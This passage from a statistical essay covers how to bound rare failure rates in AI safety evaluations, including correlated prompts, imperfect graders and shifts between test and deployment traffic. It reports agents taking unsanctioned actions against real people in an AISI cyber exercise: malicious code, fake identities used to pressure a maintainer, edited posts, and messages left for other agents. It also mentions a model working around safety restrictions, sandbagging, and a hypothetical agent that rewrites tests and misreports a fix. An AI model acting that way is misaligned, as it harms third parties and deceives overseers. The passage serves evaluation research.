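Kaur's preliminary review covered nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in all nine came with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to judge how strongly related trials depended on one another.

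Some system cards do give intervals. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single harmful requests, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points, which implies a failure rate between about 0.95% and 1.53%. If the margin is a 95% interval from the textbook formula, it corresponds to roughly 5,600 independent responses. OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals for Astra's results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

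For other tests, OpenAI's text gives only percentages, without the number of trials. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content such as web pages, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and scored 99.99% on tests of whether it follows its developers' instructions over a user's. The 99.99% could mean one failure in 10,000 trials, which gives an upper bound of 4.7 in 10,000 on the failure rate, or 100 failures in a million, which gives 1.2 in 10,000.

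Relative figures are also hard to interpret without the underlying counts. OpenAI's summary says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That would be strong evidence of improvement if the counts were 100 and 200, but the difference could easily be chance if they were one and two.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions monitored during internal use. It also reports that the monitoring found no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests. The 0.01% figure is an observed share, not an upper confidence bound. To calculate a bound for sandbagging, a reader needs to know how many completions Anthropic monitored.

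A near-perfect score can also mean that a test has become too easy to reveal differences between models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, calls the harmful-request test "saturated" at 99.78%, which is still about one failure in 450 requests. In July 2026, Anthropic summarised Claude Opus 5's performance on such requests as "high harmless response rates", which would fit both 98.76% and 99.78%.

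*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues more broadly that developers usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber threats. More precise numbers would not supply that explanation. A developer also has to say what failure rate it considers acceptable, because an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 may be reassuring for mild insults and alarming for instructions to make a weapon.

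### What a report needs to include

Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each category of harm. To interpret a clean result, readers need at least the following:

- The harm, the rule the grader used to recognise it, and what counted as one trial.
- The number of trials and the number of failures, as whole numbers in the same unit, for each category as well as in total.
- How the developer chose the prompts, and how many times the model answered each one.
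- The model version, sampling settings and system instructions, and whether any safety filters were switched on.
- The upper bound, its confidence level, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided.
- The rule for ending the test, when the developer chose it, and what other tests the developer ran for the same harm.
- The failure rate the developer considers acceptable, with the reason.
- How often the same procedure finds the harm in a model that is known to produce it.

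For a clean run of 520 prompts, a developer could write that the model answered each prompt once, the grader found no harmful answers, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

The last item in the list checks the test itself. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models suitable for this check but almost never publish how often their test finds harm in them. If the test finds no harm in those models, a clean result on a new model is no evidence that the new model is safe.

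## Repeated samples and related prompts: counting independent trials

So far, each of the 10,000 clean responses in the opening case has counted as an independent trial. Suppose the developer got them by sending 100 prompts 100 times each. If every prompt has the same failure rate, the choice of prompts makes no difference and the 95% upper bound is still 0.03%. But if each prompt either always produces harm or never does, 99 of the 100 responses to each prompt add no information. The test then has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%.

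The 0.03% bound applies to the model's failure rate if the developer sent the same 100 prompts again, in equal numbers. It is valid even if some prompts are more likely to cause failures than others, because uneven failure rates make a clean result slightly less likely than equal rates with the same average. For new prompts from the population that the 100 came from, the bound is 3%. This holds however the failures are spread across prompts, as long as the developer drew the 100 at random. Without evidence that prompts have similar failure rates, a bound of 0.03% for the whole population requires about 10,000 different prompts.

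In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for tests of ability. They call performance on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, explains that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

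The value of repeating a question depends on the task. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%: word problems about small tables, and judging whether arguments are logically valid. When the same question was repeated, the models' answers were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next. For the table problems, a tester would therefore gain more from adding questions than from repeating them.

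### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for trials that come in related groups. Suppose each group has m trials, and the correlation between any two trials in the same group is ρ. If ρ is 0, the trials are unrelated, and if it is 1, they always pass or fail together. The number of failures in a group has a variance made up of m individual variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). The total is

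m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size.

A group can be repeated answers to one prompt or different prompts written from one template. Kaur notes that test authors often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. If a test of 520 prompts in groups of 25 finds no failures, its effective sample size is about 153, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

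In the earlier example, one prompt in a thousand had an elicitation probability of 10% and the others practically zero, which implies a correlation ρ of 0.1. When failures are confined to a few equally dangerous prompts, ρ is about equal to the elicitation probability of those prompts, however rare they are.

The correlation also limits what repetition can achieve. As m grows, the effective number of trials per prompt approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 even a million answers to one prompt count for no more than 10 independent ones. If a prompt costs c₁ to write and an answer costs c₂ to generate and grade, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from

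m = √[c₁(1 − ρ) / (c₂ρ)]

answers per prompt. With ρ at 0.1, a dollar per prompt and a cent per answer, that is 30. If the developer can draw prompts from user traffic at no cost, one answer per prompt is best. Repeated answers have another use, since they show how elicitation probabilities vary between prompts, which some forecasting methods need.

### From the correlation to a bound

Kaur describes using the effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson formula as a heuristic, because the formula is defined for a whole number of independent trials and the effective sample size is usually a fraction. The effective sample size also matches only the variance of the failure count, while the bound after a test with no failures depends on the probability of seeing none. Two patterns of failure can have the same variance but different probabilities of producing no failures.

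Kaur recommends modelling the groups directly with a beta-binomial distribution. In this model, each prompt gets its own elicitation probability, drawn at random from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The answers to that prompt are then independent trials at that probability. The average failure rate is a/(a + b), the correlation ρ is 1/(a + b + 1), and the probability that m answers to one prompt are all clean is

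product over j from 0 to m − 1 of (b + j) / (a + b + j)

To get an upper bound, the tester fixes ρ and finds the average failure rate at which there is a 5% chance that no prompt produces a failure. The table shows both methods for 100 prompts with 100 clean answers each.

| Correlation, ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |
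| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.060% | 0.043% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% | 0.58% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The methods agree at the two extremes, but at ρ = 0.1 the heuristic gives a bound two and a half times as high as the beta-binomial bound. The beta-binomial bound is lower because, under that model, many prompts fail occasionally, and 100 answers to each would probably reveal some of those prompts. If a few prompts instead fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the correlation is still about 0.1 but the bound is 0.30%. So even a developer who knew ρ exactly would need some idea of how failures are distributed across prompts to set a bound.

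Testers cannot estimate the correlation ρ from a clean test, because ρ describes how failures cluster and there were no failures. If the failure rate is close enough to zero, a clean result is almost certain whatever the value of ρ, so the data fit every value equally well. Kaur's reporting form requires either an estimate of ρ from the run or an upper bound on it, and after a clean run testers can give only the upper bound.

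A developer could estimate ρ from an earlier model that failed on some of the same prompts, but retraining may have changed which prompts cause failures and how often. The safest choice is to set ρ to 1 and accept the 3% bound. Reporting the bound at several values of ρ, as in the table, at least shows readers how much it depends on the assumption.

Even two failures give some information about clustering. If all 100 prompts had the same failure rate, the chance that two failures among the 10,000 answers came from the same prompt would be about 1%. A developer who sees two failures from the same prompt should therefore suspect that the prompt strongly affects the failure rate, and should not report the ordinary bound of 0.063% as a limit for new prompts.

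### Accelerated prompt stress testing

Broadwater (2026) deliberately repeats prompts in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The method's name refers to the harsher tests that engineers use to make failures appear sooner. It stresses the model mainly by raising the temperature setting, and accelerates testing by repeating each prompt many times.

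The main experiment used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in a public benchmark called AIR-BENCH 2024. Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and another language model labelled the answers. The failure rates at temperature 0, from 9,000 answers per model, depended heavily on the definition of failure:

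| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% |

The same two models had scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 on a conventional test with three answers per prompt. Broadwater concludes that repeated sampling reveals differences that can't be seen with few samples. This is true of prompts that rarely produce failures, as Angell and colleagues showed with 10,000 answers per request.

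However, repetition cannot explain the gap in the average scores, because more answers to the same prompts make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. Under the conventional test's scoring rule, which gives half a point for an answer that neither refuses nor causes clear harm, Gemma's 9,000 answers would average about 0.88. The difference from 0.978 is too large to be chance, so the two tests were probably also run or graded differently.

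Temperature 0 is also the setting where repeating a prompt adds the least, because a model's answers are nearly identical and ρ should be close to 1. Higher temperatures did not reliably produce more failures. The failure rate for GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, and the rates for the other three models changed little, so the analogy with engineering tests is weak.

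The choice of prompts seems to matter more. In a preliminary experiment at temperature 0, Gemma failed in about 5.5% of its answers to a separate set of prompts with a similar mix of categories. In the main experiment it failed in 19.5%.

If one of the models had given 9,000 clean answers, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 0.033% for those 90 prompts. For new prompts from the same 18 categories, equally weighted, the bound could have been as high as 3.3%. For new prompts from a single category, with 500 clean answers to only five prompts, it could have been 45%.

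Broadwater allows for differences between prompts in the temperature comparison by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, to calculate the intervals. But the projection of about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma is just the observed rate multiplied by the number of queries, so it describes a service whose users send these 90 prompts in equal proportions. Broadwater says the results apply only to the prompts and settings tested, and warns that faults on the provider's servers could also make repeated answers fail together.

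### Four prompts out of 328

The published results for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, leave it unclear what counts as one trial. According to Kaur's account of the model card, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

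But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for 1,640 in all. The 1.2% is the share of prompts that produced harm within five attempts, whereas the rate per response applies to a user who sends a prompt once. If one harmful response was enough to count against a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card does not give the exact number, but it reports that one of the four prompts produced harm in about half of its attempts. Two responses to a prompt like that are far more likely to both be harmful than two responses chosen at random.

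News reports made the ambiguity harder to notice. Gizmodo wrote that Claude 2 gave a harmful response in four of more than 300 cases, which a reader could easily take as a rate per response.

Anthropic's summary for the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 is clearer about what its honesty test counted. Another AI model checked about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. A reader would still need to know how many different scenarios the sessions came from before treating them as independent trials.

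### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps on one task, and one run can contain several failures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

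If each run counts as one trial, and a run fails when it contains at least one such action, the observed failure rate is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.5%.

The 19 actions are not 19 failed trials. One agent invented several identities, used them to press a software maintainer to accept its code, and edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it. Each step followed from earlier ones, so further actions were much more likely once the agent had started. The count also depends on how investigators divide a continuous effort into separate actions, and there is no obvious number of opportunities to use as the denominator.

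The rates behind the pooled figure differ widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 34% per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, which gives a bound of about 13%. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The 13.5% therefore applies to this mix of models, and another mix could have a very different rate.

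Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. Some runs also shared a faulty task description that led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. Both problems make failures cluster, so these bounds understate the true uncertainty.

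For a repetition to be independent, Kaur requires the tester to start again from the beginning with no shared state. She applies this condition to adaptive attacks, where a whole campaign counts as one trial, but it applies equally well to agents. If an agent has internet access, restarting the test machine is not enough, because accounts and messages on outside websites remain. The tester has to remove them or block access to them before the next run.

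## Graders that miss harmful outputs

In the opening case, the grader flagged none of the 10,000 responses. The 95% bound of 3 in 10,000 therefore applies to how often the model produces responses that this grader would flag. If the grader misses some harmful responses, the model's failure rate can be higher than the bound.

Grader sensitivity, s, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader flags. If the grader never flags a harmless response, the flagged rate is s times the true failure rate p. A clean test puts the flagged rate below about 3/n, so the bound on the failure rate is

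p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

If a grader catches 90% of harmful outputs, the upper bound after 10,000 responses with none flagged rises from 3 to 3.3 in 10,000. If it catches only 20%, the bound rises to 15 in 10,000, which a perfect grader could have established with 2,000 responses. Running more trials lowers the bound but doesn't measure the grader's sensitivity, and if the grader catches no harmful outputs, no number of trials can bound the failure rate.

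### Combining two uncertainties

Testers usually estimate sensitivity by running the grader on outputs that people have labelled harmful. Suppose it catches 45 of 50. The observed sensitivity is 90%, but a grader with a true sensitivity of 80% would do at least this well about 5% of the time.

A tester can account for both uncertainties by splitting the 5% allowance for error between them. With 2.5% for each, the exact bounds are at least 78.2% for the sensitivity and at most 0.037% for the flagged rate. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the failure rate is at most 0.037%/0.782, or 0.047%, at that confidence. In a billion responses, that allows up to 470,000 harmful ones instead of 300,000. An uneven split can give a slightly lower bound. For example, assigning 4.5% to the flagged rate and 0.5% to the sensitivity gives 0.042%, which is valid if the tester chooses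 the split in advance.

| Known harmful outputs caught, of 50 | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on failure rate, 0 of 10,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.9% | 0.040% |
| 45 | 78.2% | 0.047% |
| 25 | 35.5% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.37% |
| 0 | 0% | no limit |

As the first row shows, a grader that caught every example may still miss some harmful outputs. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also allows for this, using a Bayesian calculation that does not treat an observed sensitivity of 100% as certain.

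The fourth row could describe an unfamiliar kind of harm, of which the grader catches only 20%. The bound is then 0.37%, or 3.7 million harmful responses in a billion. A developer who has tested the grader only on familiar harm would still report 0.047%. If the model produces the unfamiliar kind once in 1,000 responses, the flagged rate is 0.02%, and about 13.5% of tests will be clean. Each clean test gives a reported bound less than half the true rate, so the bound is too low far more often than the 5% the developer claims to allow.

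### False alarms and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Most graders also flag some harmless responses. If f is the share of harmless responses they flag, the flagged rate q is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for the failure rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a language model's failure rate.

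The correction works well when harm is common but poorly when it is rare. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. If 10% of 10,000 responses are harmful, it flags about 990, and the formula recovers the 10% to within about 0.7 percentage points. If only 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, the grader flags about 101, of which 100 are false alarms. The number of flags can easily vary by 20 between tests, far more than the one flag the harmful response can add. About 45% of tests produce fewer than 100 flags, which makes the estimated failure rate negative. The upper limit is typically around 0.2%, 20 times the true rate.

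This calculation assumes the tester knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the 1% comes from 10 flags on 1,000 harmless responses, its 95% interval is 0.5% to 1.8%. That uncertainty is more than 50 times as large as the failure rate the tester is trying to measure.

The formula is also unstable when s and f are close together, because it divides by their difference. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, any error in the flagged rate is five times as large in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting the difference between s and f, known as Youden's J, before relying on a corrected figure. It also cites earlier epidemiological work showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one.

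When harm is rare, people can avoid most of this problem by reviewing every flagged response and discarding the false alarms. The rate of confirmed flags is then s times p again. At an illustrative price of $2 each, reviewing 100 flags costs $200. If the reviewers confirm none, the bound is 0.047%, as before. If they confirm one, it is 0.071%.

When a grader raises no flags, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the grader's sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) conclude in *Catching One in Five* that the absence of flags cannot limit the true rate without independent human data. Here, the 50 labelled examples provide that data and make an upper bound possible.

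### How much harm current graders miss

One of the most detailed recent measurements is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published by an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. It used a group of language models to judge responses to jailbreak prompts. The judges first look for a refusal and decode any disguised text. They then give two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much it would help someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation.

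Compared with human labels on 859 responses, the judges missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of acceptable responses. Maple and colleagues used the same labels to choose this group of judges over other candidates, so its true error rates may be higher.

These error rates do not fit the benchmark's results. Across eight models, the judges flagged 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, they should have flagged about twice as many even if every response had been acceptable. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives an impossible failure rate of minus 42%. At least one of the error rates must therefore have been different on the benchmark responses, and the published figures are not enough to work out the judges' sensitivity there. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They rely instead on comparisons between models, but accept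 that the judges' errors may differ between models.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap in a system that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automated check flagged none of the conversations. Most of the defects were mishandled orders rather than the harms that safety tests look for, but in one missed case a customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming an order.

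The language model inside that check had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three categories, and it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail decision did not use the scores. A tester therefore has to measure sensitivity on the recorded verdict, after every step that turns the model's output into a failure count.

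Other studies look at how miss rates vary. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests safety judges on 300 examples, then changes the style of the outputs or alters them to fool the judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares judges with reference labels on Chinese-language responses to 21 attack methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks down its grader's errors by type of harm and by model, using 600 human-labelled responses, but calls the breakdown preliminary. Dividing 600 labels among types of harm leaves few for estimating the grader's sensitivity to each.

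### Why the miss rate is hard to measure

A grader's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of harmful outputs it grades. If half of a model's harmful outputs are of a familiar kind that the grader catches 90% of the time, and the other half are of a kind it catches 20% of the time, its overall sensitivity is 55%. The tester chooses the known examples used to measure sensitivity, and their mix may differ from what the model produces. A clean test gives the tester no harmful outputs from which to learn the real mix.

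Known examples also tend to be the obvious ones, since somebody had to notice them. If a developer collected them from the grader's own past flags, the measured sensitivity would be close to 100% whatever the true sensitivity was. A milder version of this problem affects the MLCommons benchmark, for which Maple and colleagues kept a test prompt only if their automatic evaluator had judged the responses of at least two out of 12 models to be unsafe. The test was therefore less likely to include prompts whose harmful responses the evaluator tends to miss.

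Graders may also be less reliable on new attacks. The 859 labelled responses include no examples of two attacks added to the benchmark later, and Maple and colleagues left one attack out of the results because the evaluator could not handle it properly. Three of the eight models also appeared safer under attack than on plain requests. They may really have been safer, or they may have failed to interpret the disguised prompts. Maple and colleagues also list the possibility that the evaluator failed to interpret disguised answers, in which case it counted some harmful answers as safe.

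A grader's sensitivity measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler asked a language model to mark biology answers from two other models. The difference between the grader's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. These were right-or-wrong exam questions, and judging harm usually takes more interpretation.

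Human labels are imperfect too. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses for MLCommons, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement, but 0.54 and 0.63 for the two underlying scores. A single person labelled the rest. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two people read the same 80 conversations. One found 15 defects and the other found 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one person had missed a real defect. If labellers overlook the same subtle harm as the grader, those outputs are left out of the known harmful examples, and the grader's measured sensitivity is too high.

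### Auditing unflagged outputs

A developer can also check the grader by asking people to read a random sample of the outputs it passed. If they read 1,000 and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of passed outputs that are harmful is 0.3%. This check requires no assumption about the grader, but it is itself a rare-event test, and with only 1,000 trials its bound is about six times the 0.047% obtained from the 50 known examples. Matching that figure would take about 6,350 clean reviews, and the result would still depend on the reviewers noticing harm.

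The audit provides even less information about the miss rate itself. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses and the grader misses a tenth of the failures, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged responses for every missed failure they find, at a cost of $200,000. An audit this small can still expose a very bad grader when failures are common, as in the coffee-ordering system, where reading a few dozen conversations would have been enough.

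If reviewers mainly see the outputs about which the grader was unsure, confidence intervals can miss the true failure rate too often, even after correcting for the uneven sampling. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of this type on 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Each method could check the true label of 2.5% of the transactions. When a model's predictions guided the choice, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 63% to 82% of repetitions, depending on the method. With purely random selection, they contained it in 92.1%.

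Wu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes made the guided methods worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods were unlikely to select them, even though half of the selection weight was random. A sample without those frauds makes the estimate too low and the interval too narrow. A safety grader that confidently rates harmful outputs as safe would create the same problem, so a developer who wants an upper bound is better off with a random audit.

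### Corrections for language-model judges

Several groups have adapted statistical corrections to evaluations graded by language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the Rogan-Gladen formula with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. In the paper's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

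Lee and colleagues' interval can be very wide when harm is rare. In the earlier example, the grader flagged none of the 10,000 responses and caught 45 of 50 harmful examples. Suppose the tester also runs it on 50 harmless examples and gets no false alarms. The interval then runs from zero to 1.9%, and its upper end is about 40 times the earlier bound of 0.047%. Nearly all of the width comes from the false-alarm rate, which 50 examples cannot measure precisely. The split bound can be calculated without this rate, because false alarms only add flags and the grader flagged none of the 10,000 responses.

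Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than having people label a random sample of the same size. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses does so only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the range is about 1% to 99%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would have to be wrong less than about once in 10,000 responses. The condition is much easier to meet if people remove all the false alarms. At low failure rates, the judge then needs only to catch more than half of the harmful responses, although reviewing the flags adds to the cost.

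In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a chosen threshold, which they illustrate with a threshold of 25%. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a modest number of false alarms can make the test impossible to pass. Suppose the grader caught 45 of 50 harmful examples and flagged 1 of 100 harmless ones. Under their formula, a model tested on 10,000 responses would pass only if its flagged rate were below about minus 0.6%, so it would fail even with no flagged responses.

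Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged rate without a separate estimate of sensitivity. People label a random sample of responses, and the tester adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels to the flagged rate. But if the sample contains no grader errors and the full test has no flags, the standard interval has zero width, like the textbook formula's interval after a test with no failures. In the fraud data, random samples contained between five and six frauds on average, and coverage was already slightly below 95%. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, people would have to label about 56,000 responses to expect that many harmful ones.

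The choice of method also determines which labels are useful. Lee and colleagues explain that prediction-powered inference requires a labelled sample in which harm is about as common as in the test. A collection of 50 known harmful outputs doesn't meet this requirement, but the Rogan-Gladen approach can use it if the grader is as likely to catch those examples as the harm the model actually produces.

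### Harm the grader is not shown

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A coding agent might write in its reasoning that it could not fix a bug and will rewrite the test so that it always passes, then report in its final message that the bug is fixed. A grader that receives only the final message has nothing to flag, so its sensitivity to this kind of deception is close to zero, and a clean result puts no useful upper bound on how often the deception occurs. Sandbagging poses a similar problem, since a deliberately wrong answer can look identical to an honest mistake.

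A judge that scores only the last reply can also miss failures that depend on earlier messages. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a customer asks two questions about caffeine and then says "just confirm my order". Whether the agent confirms the right order depends on what it proposed several messages earlier, which such a judge cannot check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also had their graders label only the final assistant turn. This made sense because an older model had written the earlier turns, but it means the measured rates cover only misbehaviour in a single turn.

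Giving the grader the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what it is doing. A developer can measure the benefit by collecting examples in which the reasoning reveals the harm but the answer does not, then running the grader on them with and without the reasoning. If the grader catches none of 50 such examples without the reasoning, a test of 10,000 responses with none flagged sets no upper limit on the rate of this kind of harm. If it catches 40 of the 50 with the reasoning, the same test result sets a limit of 0.056%.

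## When test prompts differ from deployment traffic

If the grader in the opening case catches every harmful response, the 95% upper bound of 0.03% holds for new prompts from the population that the developer sampled, but users may send different ones. Suppose one kind of prompt always produces harm and makes up 1 in 100,000 of that population. A test of 10,000 prompts will usually be clean. If the developer sells the model to a company whose staff send almost only that kind of prompt, nearly every response will be harmful. Kaur uses this kind of case to show that a clean test sets no limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions.

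### Three linking assumptions

Let Q(x) be the probability of input x in the test, P(x) its probability in deployment, and h(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The failure rate is the sum of Q(x)h(x) over all inputs in the test, and the sum of P(x)h(x) in deployment. If b is the upper bound from the test, any one of these assumptions gives a bound for deployment:

| Assumption | Bound for deployment | Example with b = 0.03% |
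|---|---|---|
| No input is more than W times as common in deployment as in the test | W × b | W = 10 gives 0.3% |
| The total variation distance between P and Q is at most d | b + d | d = 1% gives 1.03% |
| A share a of deployment traffic is of kinds the test did not cover, and the rest has the same distribution as the test | (1 − a) × b + a | a = 0.1% gives 0.13% |

The cap W works because every term in the deployment sum is at most W times the matching term in the test sum. It fails if deployment includes even one input that had no chance of appearing in the test.

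The total variation distance d between the test and deployment distributions, P and Q, is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs x. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. At worst, the model fails on every input that is more common in deployment than in testing and on no others, which makes the deployment failure rate higher than the test failure rate by d.

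The formula for uncovered traffic assumes that the model fails on all of it. If 0.1% of traffic is uncovered and the bound on the rest is 0.03%, the overall bound is 0.999 × 0.03% + 0.1%, or about 0.13%. In a billion responses, that allows 1.3 million harmful ones, including a million from traffic the test did not cover. A clean test ten times as long would lower the overall bound only to 0.103%. The developer would gain more by studying the uncovered prompts, because evidence that the model fails on at most a tenth of them would lower the bound to 0.04%.

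W is hard to estimate. If medical questions make up 1% of the test and 5% of deployment, W is at least 5, but the ratio could be much larger for particular medical questions. The total variation distance is even harder to estimate, because two samples of long conversations will have almost no inputs in common, even if they come from the same population.

The uncovered share is easier to estimate, because people can read a random sample of real traffic and count the prompts that the test could not have included. If they read 10,000 prompts and find none, and each bound gets half of the 5% error allowance, then the uncovered share and the failure rate on the rest are each at most 0.037%, so the overall rate is at most 0.074%. This still assumes that the covered traffic has the same mix of prompts as the test.

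### Prompts chosen because they are hard

Developers often choose test prompts on which earlier models did badly. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the main tests of disallowed content use conversations from real traffic that OpenAI "deliberately created to be difficult", and OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues give the failure rates of GPT-5.4 on these hard prompts and in ordinary ChatGPT use:

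| Category | Hard prompts | Ordinary traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | 0 |

In the first three rows, the failure rate on hard prompts is far higher than the ordinary rate. In the last two, the model has no failures on hard prompts, although it does fail in use. These zeros can occur because a new model may fail on different prompts from the old one. Suppose two models each fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts, but never on the same prompt. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first model fails every time and the second never does, although they are equally safe.

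OpenAI converts one hard test into an estimate for ordinary use. Its bias test has more than 600 prompts, chosen to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, and OpenAI divides the result by 10. This is in effect a linking assumption with a fixed factor of one tenth. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, often gave biased answers to these prompts, so the factor may be wrong for a newer model. The ratios in the table also suggest that no single factor would suit every kind of harm.

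### Prompts that the developer has already used

Reusing test prompts usually makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model fails on 1% of one kind of prompt, and a developer finds five failures among 520. The developer trains the model until it handles those five correctly, runs the same 520 again, and finds no failures. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.57%. But if the model has only learned to refuse those five prompts, it still fails on about 1% of new ones, and a fresh set of 520 would have only a 0.5% chance of producing no failures.

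OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a tool's output) on examples split off from the training data. It acknowledges that the results therefore do not represent how well the model resists new attacks.

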